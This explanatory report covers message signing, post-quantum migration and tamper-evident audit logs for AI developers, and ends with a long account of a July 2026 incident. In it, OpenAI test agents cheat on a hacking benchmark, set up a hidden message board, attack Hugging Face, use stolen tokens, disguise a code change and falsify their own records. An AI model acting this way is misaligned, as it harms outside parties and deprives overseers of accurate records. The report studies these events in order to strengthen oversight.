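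An agent that can run code might still see through the disguise by finding the verification service, or by fetching the company's public keys and looking for signatures to test. It might also notice that real tools reject unsigned approvals and simulated ones don't. Testers could make the simulated tools reject them too, and could sign invented messages with test keys that only those tools accept. They shouldn't use the lead's real key, because that would create valid signatures on things she never said. This adds work, but testers already have to imitate calendars, file systems and colleagues' habits to make a simulation convincing.

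### Preparing to change the algorithm

All these signing methods depend on mathematics that an attacker can't undo. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public. It said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that use different mathematics and that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), eight companies including both developers had supported a US government call for a faster transition.

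The statement doesn't specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. If a signature scheme failed badly, a forger could work out the lead's private key from her public key. The forger could then sign messages as her without needing her hardware device, her fingerprint or the separate screen.

A company also can't assume that a new signature algorithm will stay secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate not yet in use, so the attack harmed no working system. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this is about the best time for AI to become good at breaking algorithms, because the world is still choosing its new ones.

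A signing system should therefore make its algorithm easy to replace, but a verifier shouldn't accept whatever algorithm a message names, because a forger will name the weakest one, or none at all. The tokens that Claude Tag presents use a single algorithm, ES256, which belongs to the older elliptic-curve family, and Anthropic tells customers to reject anything else. That is good practice, but Anthropic and every customer who checks the tokens will have to change their settings when the algorithm changes. During a changeover, a company can sign each message with both the old and new algorithms and require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

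The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ES256. The imaginary developer's 200,000 messages a day would need about 484 megabytes of signatures a day, which is easy to store. Replacing hardware would probably cost more than storage, because many security keys can't add a new algorithm after they leave the factory, and the company might have to buy new ones for its 4,000 staff.

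If somebody breaks the lead's signature algorithm in 2028, they could forge an approval dated 2026, and an auditor couldn't tell it from a real one by the signature alone. The company can make such forgeries detectable by recording hashes of its signed messages now, while the signatures are still secure, in a log where nobody can backdate entries.

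## Audit logs that reveal later changes

An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept for later inspection. If the research lead denied sending her go-ahead, a good log would help an investigator find out which account and program had sent the message, and whether anyone had changed the message since. It would also expose a forged approval with a false date, because the log would have no entry for the approval on that date.

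None of this works if someone can rewrite the log without being detected. Most logs are ordinary files or databases that an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's access, can often edit. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make such edits detectable.

### What an entry needs to contain

To help settle who sent the nine-word message, its log entry should include:

- the account
- the credential, such as a login session or a delegated token (a token issued to an agent would point away from the lead)
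- the device
- the application, such as the chat app on her phone or an agent's connector
- the time, from a clock that the sender can't set
- a hash of the text, to compare with the message now in the channel

Each edit or deletion should get its own entry with the same details, and the original entry should stay.

A plain hash of a short message gives little privacy, because anyone who can read the log could hash a few likely messages, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matches. The logging software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and storing that number with the message rather than in the log.

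Even a complete log entry may not show that the lead didn't send the message. If an AI agent on her laptop posts through the chat session open in her browser, the entry will record the account, session, device and application that she uses herself. The investigator would need a second log, of the agent's actions, to check whether it sent that text at that time.

### Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

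Slack and Microsoft record different parts of this evidence. The table covers Slack's audit log, the fields common to all Microsoft 365 audit records, and Microsoft's events for messages.

| Evidence | Slack | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Yes | Yes |
| Credential | Session number, missing in some entries | Session and token numbers, optional |
| Device | Internet address and type of browser | Internet address, sometimes an app's |
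| Application | Only if an app triggered the event | Optional |
| Text or hash of the message | No | No common field |
| Ordinary new message | No event listed | Yes, in Teams and Exchange |
| Edited message | No event listed | Yes, in Teams |

Only customers on Enterprise plans get this log, according to Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists the event most useful to the lead, which records an AI app sending a message on a user's behalf through Slack's server for outside AI programs. If an agent had sent the go-ahead that way, the log would contain this event.

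But an agent could also have used her token without going through that server, or typed the message in her browser. Slack's list has no event for an ordinary post, so in either case the log might contain nothing about the message, just as if she had typed it herself. The missing AI event would be poor evidence against her. Slack also warns that its published list is incomplete.

Slack keeps old versions of edited messages only if the customer has chosen a retention setting that tracks edits. Under the other settings, someone with the lead's token could change "not yet" to "go ahead" and leave no copy of the original. Slack does log changes to the retention settings.

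Microsoft records more about individual messages, including events for posting and updating a Teams message and for sending an email. For email, it also distinguishes the mailbox's owner from a delegate who has permission to send as the owner. The log would therefore identify a human assistant who used her own account, but an agent that used the lead's token would probably appear as the owner.

The user types in Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* include guests, administrators and applications but not AI agents. Microsoft's newer records identify agents better. Microsoft says the records for its Copilot assistants can include an agent's name and version and the identifiers of the prompt and response. In Entra, Microsoft's login system, an agent with its own user account appears under user events, and Microsoft tells investigators to check the "agentType" property to distinguish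 it from a person. According to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, a company's existing alerts won't detect the new values until somebody updates them.

Google Workspace keeps separate logs for Gmail, for its chat service and for the access tokens that outside apps hold. An investigator may have to match entries from two of these logs by account and time to find out whether an app sent a particular message.

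These logs can also have gaps. Microsoft keeps mailbox records for 90 days by default and Copilot records for 180. An administrator can exempt a chosen user from mailbox logging. One of the commands for checking whether logging is on for a mailbox always returns "True", whatever the real setting, and Microsoft tells administrators to use a different one. According to TechTarget, switching off auditing for the whole company does leave a record of who did it.

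### A chain of four entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, as in Git. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *h*ᵢ is its hash, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

starting from an agreed value such as a row of zeros. The table shows a log of four messages about a training run. The hashes are invented, and shortened from 64 characters to four.

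| Entry | Message | Original hash | Hash after entry 2 is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee: "We have opened the review of run 41." | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Lead: "Not yet, two tests are missing." | b20f | e671 |
| 3 | Evaluator: "I've uploaded the missing tests." | 93d4 | 0c9b |
| 4 | Engineer: "When can we start?" | 5ae8 | d835 |

Suppose a forger changes the lead's message in entry 2 to "The review is done, you can start the run" but leaves the stored hashes alone. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. Entry 1 gives 7c1e, which matches the stored hash. Entry 2 now gives e671, but the stored hash is b20f, so the auditor knows someone has altered the entry.

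The forger could replace b20f with e671. The check would then fail at entry 3, because its text combined with e671 gives 0c9b instead of 93d4. To hide the change, he has to recompute every later hash, which changes the final one to d835. The altered chain then passes every internal check, and the auditor can detect the forgery only if somebody out of the forger's reach has kept the original final hash, 5ae8. The auditor also needs that hash to detect entries cut off the end, since entries 1 and 2 alone make a valid chain.

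*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a system for controlling and logging what AI agents do, which links log entries in a chain of hashes. The system's checking software finds the first break in the chain and reports whether an entry is missing, altered or linked to the wrong previous entry. It also supplies the latest hash, which the company can store somewhere that blocks later changes. The paper acknowledges that without this outside copy, someone with enough privileges could rewrite the entire log undetected.

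The more often the company exports the latest hash, the fewer messages a forger who controls the log can rewrite. If the imaginary developer exported it once an hour, the forger could still rewrite everything logged since the last export, about 4,200 messages on average.

### Proving that one message is in the log

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to a chain ending in 5ae8, the auditor has to work through every entry after it. The imaginary developer's messages would fill a log of 80 million events in 400 days. For a log of that size, Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contains one randomly chosen event. Their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

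It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For the same four messages:

1. The log hashes each message separately, giving *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes them in pairs, giving *p* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *q* = *H*(*c*, *d*).
3. It hashes those two together, giving the root, *r* = *H*(*p*, *q*).

The root depends on every message. Suppose the engineer already has a reliable copy of the root and wants to check the lead's message in entry 2. The log gives him *a* and *q*, which make up an inclusion proof. He hashes the message to get *b*, combines *b* with *a* to get *p*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the root, *r*, the message is in the log exactly as he has it. He doesn't need to see the other three messages.

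In a log of four messages, a proof contains two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a proof for a log of *n* messages contains about log₂ *n* hashes. For a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) messages, roughly five days' worth at the developer, each proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total.

An audit log of this kind needs little computing power. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, fast enough to log a day of the developer's messages in under two minutes.

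### Two histories and outside witnesses

An auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown since the last inspection. Suppose she saved the root *r* on Monday, when the log had four messages, and by Tuesday it has eight. The log gives her one hash, *s*, which covers the four new messages. She checks that *H*(*r*, *s*) equals Tuesday's root. If it does, Tuesday's log begins with Monday's four messages, unaltered and in the same order. This is called a consistency proof, and it needs a few more hashes when the old log's size isn't a power of two. Once the check succeeds, she can discard Monday's root.

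But the log's operator could keep two histories, showing the engineer one in which the lead wrote "go ahead" and the auditor one in which she wrote "not yet". Each history can grow for years with valid inclusion and consistency proofs. The engineer and the auditor would discover the discrepancy only by comparing roots.

Crosby and Wallach require whoever adds an event to send the resulting signed root to auditors immediately. The auditors compare the roots they have received and demand consistency proofs between them. This can detect tampering only if at least one auditor is honest and someone does the checking.

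Outside witnesses can do this automatically. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the old root and the new one. Suppose there are five witnesses and the engineer's software requires signatures from four. An operator with two histories would need four signatures on each, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do.

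The witnesses don't need to read any messages. They could be other companies, universities or even rival AI developers, although a rival would learn how fast the log was growing. Two recent proposals for logging AI agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), instead publish such values on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. This also puts the values out of the company's control, but using a few witnesses would probably be simpler.

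Departments can give one another a weaker version of the same protection. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, suggest that machines regularly record one another's latest hashes. If the code repository's log included the chat log's current hash, a forger would have to alter both logs, though an agent with access to the whole company might be able to do that.

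### Logs of certificates and keys

The best-known logs of this kind record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a certificate authority made a mistake or an intruder tricked it, a stranger could get a valid certificate for lab.example. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where a domain's owner can look for any it didn't request. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) notes that Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach describe. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), a paper that applies the same idea to AI agents' actions.

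Key transparency uses such a log for people's keys, so that whoever controls the company's key directory can't secretly add a false key for the lead. If the company logs every change to the directory, the engineer's software can refuse any key that isn't in the log, and the lead's phone can alert her when a key she never registered appears under her name.

The alert might arrive after the forger has used the key to start a training run. A company could reduce this risk by blocking new keys from signing approvals for a day. The lead would then have time to see the alert and object.

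### Erasing old keys

The computer that writes the log may itself be broken into. Schneier and Kelsey show how to protect the entries it wrote before that, using a secret key that keeps changing:

1. The logging computer and a separate trusted computer agree on a starting key, *A*₀.
2. For each new entry *j*, the logging computer computes a message authentication code with the current key, *A*ⱼ. The code covers the hash chain up to that point.
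3. It hashes the key to get the next one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ).
4. It permanently erases *A*ⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only *A*₅₀₁. He can't reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, so he can't produce valid codes for altered versions of entries 1 to 500. This protection of earlier entries is called forward security. The trusted computer still has *A*₀, so it can compute every later key and check the entries.

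The intruder can still delete old entries, but the trusted computer will detect this when it next collects the log. He can also write whatever he likes from entry 501 onwards. The scheme depends on the trusted computer being trustworthy, because anyone with *A*₀ can forge the whole log. There is also a version that uses signatures, which an outside auditor would have more reason to believe.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that forward security is unnecessary if the logging computer has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted one, since it can send each entry there immediately. Office computers normally have such a connection. Forward security is more useful for a laptop that spends a day offline, or for the minutes between transfers.

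### True records of false messages

Kelsey later added a caveat, quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the logging machine is "honest when the logs are written". If an agent posts the go-ahead through the lead's account and the log names only the account, every hash, witness and erased key will protect that misleading entry. This might hurt the lead, because a disciplinary panel told that the log is tamper-evident could conclude that she must have written the message.

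Hashes also can't reveal events that were never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that if software leaves out a forbidden action, the entries it did write are still correctly signed and chained, and outside copies of the hashes still match.

The same paper cites an experiment on a log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, kept of its own activity. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The harness's hash chain flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The comparison shows that a hash chain adds little when the recorder is unreliable, though an agent actively looking for a route the outside log didn't cover would be a harder test.

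An agent should not be able to alter the program that records its messages. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public, and investigators found falsified agent records after the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. An agent that writes its own log can leave out a message to an engineer without having to break a hash function.

At the imaginary developer, a separate program could handle every message that an agent sends:

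1. The agent gives the program the text and the destination.
2. The program logs the text's hash, the agent's identity and the person it is working for.
3. It sends the message, using a credential that the agent can't read.
4. It logs the chat platform's reply, including the message's identifier.

The program that sends messages has to log each one before sending it, because otherwise a crash between the two steps would leave a sent message with no entry. The company should also keep agents from changing the program's code without human approval, a safeguard that is easy to overlook where agents write much of the code.

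An agent might still post another way, such as through the lead's open browser. The company can look for such messages by comparing its log with the platform's records. If the platform has 9,412 messages from agents on a given day and the company's log has 9,411, one went out by another route. This comparison wouldn't catch a message that the platform had attributed to the lead herself.

A log run by the company's staff also requires outsiders to trust those staff. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes this point about any log run by the same operator as the agents it records. A security team separate from the people running the agents is probably independent enough for everyday disputes, but it wouldn't be if a regulator suspected the company itself of changing a safety finding.

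Incomplete logs are better at showing that an agent sent a message than at showing that no agent did. To clear the lead, an investigator may need only one reliable entry that shows an agent sending the post in her name. But if an employee who did leak blames an agent, the company has to show that no agent sent the message, which takes records that would have captured any such message. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* draws the same distinction for claims about agents' conduct, where a single authenticated action can refute a claim of good behaviour but confirming the claim takes independent records of everything relevant.

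### What detailed logs reveal about staff

A log that could clear the lead would also show whom she writes to, how often and at what hours, even if it contained no message text. Some logs reveal more. Slack lets customers create a role whose holders can export the previous 90 days of staff searches, sorted by person, search term and date. Someone with that role could find out who had looked up the whistleblowing policy. Microsoft stores people's exchanges with AI apps in their mailboxes and describes how a company's investigators can search them. An employee who asked an assistant to help word a complaint about her manager might not expect investigators to be able to find the exchange.

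This could damage safety as well as privacy. Staff who think managers read the logs may discuss their worries about a model on personal phones instead, where the company can't check who wrote what and other colleagues don't see the warning.

Storage costs won't limit the collection. At 500 bytes an entry, a year of the developer's messages would fill about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The limits have to come from policy and design, and several of the logging proposals include some:

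- *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry by default, and the company can reveal one event without revealing the rest.
- Schneier and Kelsey give each entry its own encryption key, so an investigator can receive the keys for approvals but not for ordinary conversation.
- *aiAuthZ* makes an entry's contents unreadable after a set period but keeps the hashes, so the chain still passes its checks.
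- Crosby and Wallach's log can delete old events of an agreed type and prove that it deleted nothing else.

Companies can also monitor who reads the logs and limit what reviewers see. Slack records when someone searches or exports its audit log, and one of Microsoft's tools for reviewing staff messages replaces names with pseudonyms.

Deciding how long to keep the details is harder. Microsoft keeps mailbox records for 90 days by default, so if the lead learns in October that somebody is using a post from March against her, the records from March will be gone. Keeping everything for years would help her, but it would also give a hostile manager years of material. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full details of approvals, safety findings and emergency instructions for several years. For ordinary messages, the company could delete device and network details after a few months and keep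 only the salted hashes, which are computed with a random number.

A hash is useful only to someone who still has the original message and its random number. The company could let the lead keep her own messages and their random numbers, along with the inclusion proofs and the roots that the witnesses signed. She could then prove that the log had contained her "not yet" message even if the company had deleted or withheld its copy.

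## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: signed messages and uncertain records

Investigators of a July 2026 incident had to work from records with several of these weaknesses. AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a message board that nobody had meant them to have. Many of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Near the end, some began signing their messages so that others couldn't use their names.

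OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. At the same time, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

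### A message board inside a hacking test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program by using one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and many found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages.

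About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which Greenblatt (2026) describes as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat. Most of them hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

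The agents ran the board much like a workplace. They assigned one another tasks, gave particular agents ownership of shared files, and used words such as HOLD, GO and VETO to pause, approve or block a plan. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that coordinator.

In one case, a team had agreed that only one agent, B, could write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't answer, a teammate, D, announced that it would put back its own copy unless someone vetoed the plan before a countdown ended. Nobody did, so D restored the file, and B later returned and thanked D. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan before going ahead.

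These customs worked only if agents used their own names, because an impostor's veto would have stopped D just as a real one would.

### Names that any agent could type

Each agent chose its own name and typed it into the text of its messages. Many took their names from their tasks, so two agents with the same task could be named 23619B and 23619E. The board had no logins to tell them apart. One agent noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone".

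Even so, most of the names seem to have been used honestly. Wijk and colleagues at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent, but after tracing messages back through the agents' transcripts, they concluded that it usually did.

An agent could even fail to recognise its own messages. Technical faults sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state, erasing its recent memory but leaving its messages on the board. One agent reasoned about messages that it had written but did not remember sending, so it could not have reliably told another agent whether they were genuine.

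At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent told the board that it had accidentally impersonated another agent by confusing their names, and had set off something it didn't intend. Around half an hour later, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key and announced that future GO messages would need a signature because of the false one.

### 19 keys and 429 signatures

The agents' scheme used Ed25519, a standard signature algorithm. An agent posted its public key beside its name and added a signature to the end of each important message. Other agents could check the signature against the posted key.

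By about 08:00, another agent had checked CDA23's signature and told the board it was valid. A third agent created a key it meant to use only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements.

At least 19 agents posted keys by the end of the day, all within about two and a half hours. Together they signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90 of these, the five busiest signers accounted for 260, and three agents signed only one each.

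Wijk and colleagues count 63,363 ordinary messages over the whole period, so fewer than 1% had signatures. That percentage makes signing look rarer than it was, because the agents had been using the board for more than four days before the first key appeared, and traffic had peaked on 11 July. The total also appears to leave out about 3,800 coordination messages, the kind that CDA23 wanted agents to sign. The share of GO messages with signatures after 07:33 on 13 July would be a better measure, but Wijk and colleagues don't give it.

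The scheme's main weakness was that agents trusted the first key posted under a name. If an impostor had posted a key as CDA23 before the real CDA23 did, the impostor's signatures would have passed every check. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had posted the key, which was enough to prevent another accidental mix-up but not a deliberate impersonation.

At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. The agent asked itself whether to verify a message that appeared to come from another agent, FreshX. It then acted on the message and told the board that it had done so "per SIGNED" authorisation. The evidence is somewhat limited, because the investigators published only a paraphrase of this reasoning and couldn't interpret part of it. But if the agent did skip the check, a forger could have fooled it by ending a message with 86 random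 characters, the length of a real signature.

Even when agents checked a signature properly, it didn't show that the signer had the authority to give orders. CDA23 was coordinating much of the agents' hacking that day, so its valid signatures helped other agents to follow orders it had no right to give. Its motives are partly a guess, because Wijk and colleagues didn't find the agent that set up the scheme in their transcripts. A later group of agents found the board after 13 July and signed many more messages, but these fell outside the period OpenAI had asked the investigators to study.

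### How the investigators rebuilt the record

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them.

They looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date. If the agent saw the time *t*ₐ at step *a* and the time *t*_b at step *b*, they estimated the time of a step *k* in between as

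*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose the clock showed 14:00 at step 20 and 14:10 at step 60. Step 40 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 14:05. This estimate assumes every step took equally long. If step 21 alone took nine minutes, step 40 happened after 14:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The tests were weighted towards busy stretches with many clock readings. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but it might not be enough to tell whether an approval came before or after the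 action it was meant to approve.

The choice of transcripts mattered more. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Both sides checked this set and found it far from complete, and OpenAI estimated that it covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which came from a simple search for mentions of the board and included some they already had. They learned only on this visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published a more reassuring account.

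To measure how complete the larger collection was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely source for six more, but could not trace the last. They concluded that the collection covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with most of the gaps caused by technical resets and transcripts that ended early. This test could reveal missing transcripts but not deleted messages, because the sample included only messages still on the board.

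Agents could have deleted messages from the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way, but they had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made it.

The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had redacted the transcripts and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when it replaced the software store and erased an earlier board. They saw only one transcript from before that change. They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

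Even OpenAI would have had trouble working out which agent did what on the earlier board. It had given many of its research agents the same credential for the software store, so a record of the credential's use couldn't show which agent had used it. OpenAI removed the credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, after agents had misused it to gain wider access. The agents on the later board still had no individual logins, so the investigators had to trace each message through the transcripts.

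Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act by an agent in the attack without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

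### Two accounts of the agents' logs

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained falsified records of what the agents had done. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". (The graders are programs that score the agents' work, and the monitors look for misbehaviour.)

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. OpenAI doesn't describe any such records. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader looking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs.

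OpenAI may instead mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it. Wijk and colleagues didn't find a successful case of that either. On this reading, the entries stayed as recorded, but some were already false when the system recorded them, so a hash chain would not have helped.

The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published their own, so they don't discuss its claim. Their evidence is more specific, with at least 96 affected transcripts and several examples, so OpenAI's claim is probably too broad. The practical harm still seems to have been small. Every falsified record they found was an obvious, small-scale test, and they found no agent using the technique to hide something important. They acknowledge that they could have missed subtler cases.

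### Whether the agents had better tools than OpenAI

A harsh conclusion is that the agents had better ways of checking the truth than the people running them. The agents began signing messages within an hour of one case of mistaken identity. OpenAI, with far more time and money, gave investigators transcripts that had no times for individual actions, were missing material lost in resets, and contained entries that agents had falsified. On this view, software that the agents could not access should have signed and timestamped a record of every action, and linked the records so that nobody could remove one unnoticed.

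The proposed remedy is sensible. In its published plan, OpenAI promises stronger isolation, much more monitoring and faster shutdowns, but doesn't mention signed or tamper-evident records. Signing would help only if the agents couldn't interfere with an action before the software recorded it, so the isolation has to come first.

The comparison with the agents is much weaker. Their signatures covered 429 messages, whereas the investigators could trace 99 of their 100 sampled messages to a likely source without signatures. The agents also had an easier problem, because they wanted to know which agent had posted an order, while the investigators wanted to know what hundreds of agents had done. An agent could have put a valid signature on a false report about its own actions.

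OpenAI also had evidence from outside its own systems. When it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the outside account where the agents had stored files. Neither company could have produced that match by editing its own logs.

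Better records wouldn't have prevented some of the most important failures, because OpenAI had accurate evidence early and did not act on it in time. On 27 June, its security staff correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see how significant the messages were.

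The agents didn't tell a person about the cheating or the attack either. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others posted about it on the message board instead.

OpenAI plans to train its agents to resist manipulation over "non-verified channels", where they can't be sure who is writing. The training could make an agent slower to follow a stranger's orders, but it still relies on the model's judgment, and in July many agents joined an attack they knew was outside their task.

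### No message forged in an employee's name

Neither report describes an agent forging a message in an employee's name. The agents worked in test environments, not in OpenAI's office email and chat, and the names they confused on the board belonged to other agents. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The incident is therefore not an example of a false go-ahead in the research lead's name, though a few events came close.

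The agents obtained several kinds of credentials for Hugging Face's workplace messaging system, including a user's token, and confirmed that the credentials worked. That token might have let an agent post as the user, but OpenAI doesn't report that any agent did so.

One agent found a way to send email from a system that the agents had broken into. It considered politely emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but worried that this would be social engineering (tricking a person to get around security). It asked for consent or a veto on the unauthorised message board the agents were using. Another agent vetoed the idea and the first one obeyed, so in this case an unsigned message prevented harm.

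In another case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description that hid its purpose. The change was never merged, but the proposal would have misled a reviewer about both who made it and what it did.

The nearest case to a forged message involved a request for access to a dataset. An agent had several stolen Hugging Face tokens and picked one whose account looked well established, because a request from that account was more likely to be approved. Anyone who received the request would have seen the name of an account holder who had not made it. The person impersonated would have been a Hugging Face user, not a colleague at an AI developer, but the agent had still chosen the name based on how much other people would trust it.

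## Confirming the messages that matter most

An AI developer can use strong checks on its most important messages because it sends few of them. If the imaginary developer made its staff touch a security key before sending each of their 200,000 daily messages, at two seconds a touch, this would take about 111 hours of staff time a day. If 200 of those messages were high-stakes approvals, and somebody spent two minutes confirming each one by a different route from the one it arrived on (out-of-band confirmation), that would take under seven hours. The message counts and the time per check are assumptions.

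The 111 hours would be manageable, since they come to only 100 seconds per employee. The larger problem is that people who touch a key 50 times a day will soon stop looking at what they are signing. Two-minute confirmations for every message would be impractical, because they would take about 6,700 hours a day, the full working time of more than 800 people.

The seven hours are an underestimate in some ways. A phone call occupies two people, so the true figure may be nearer 13 hours. The engineer may also have to wait until morning if the research lead is asleep. That delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks, but it could matter a great deal during a break-in, so the company would need to name deputies in advance.

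### Which messages to protect

The developer could require confirmation of any message that would do at least one of these things if somebody acted on it:

- cause something that is hard to reverse
- lower a safeguard, such as monitoring or a safety warning
- grant access to systems or data
- start a large training run or release a model
- accuse a person of wrongdoing

The first criterion would cover most of the others if people applied it perfectly, but they would often misjudge what they can reverse. An administrator can cancel an agent's access in seconds, for instance, but can't take back what the agent has already copied.

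Some borderline messages show where the criteria need judgment.

| Message | Confirm before acting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Start a ten-minute test on one chip." | No | A mistake would cost almost nothing. |
| "Pause run 41, the results look odd." | No | The engineer can usually resume the run, and waiting might be worse. |
| "Delete every copy of the model, it's compromised." | Yes | It sounds like a safety measure, but nobody could undo it. |
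| "That alarming result was a bug, carry on." | Yes | It withdraws a warning. |
| "Skip the fact check in future reviews." (to an agent) | Yes | It lowers a safeguard in every later review. |
| "Add the new intern to the project channel." | Sometimes | An agent in the channel may open restricted files for anyone there. |
| "I think my manager leaked the results." | Not before looking into it | The company should check who wrote it before using it as evidence. |

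A good default is to let people stop things on weak evidence that a message is genuine, but require confirmation before they start them again. A forger could exploit this by repeatedly pausing runs, which would be expensive, but the company would notice.

The criteria work less well on a series of small requests. Five grants of access might each look harmless but together let an agent read the company's most sensitive code. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Software that tracks every grant could check what they allow in combination, which a person answering one message can't do.

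The sender shouldn't decide whether a message needs confirmation, because a forger would mark it as routine. It's safer for the system that carries out the action to require confirmation, whatever the message looks like.

### What companies have learned from payment fraud

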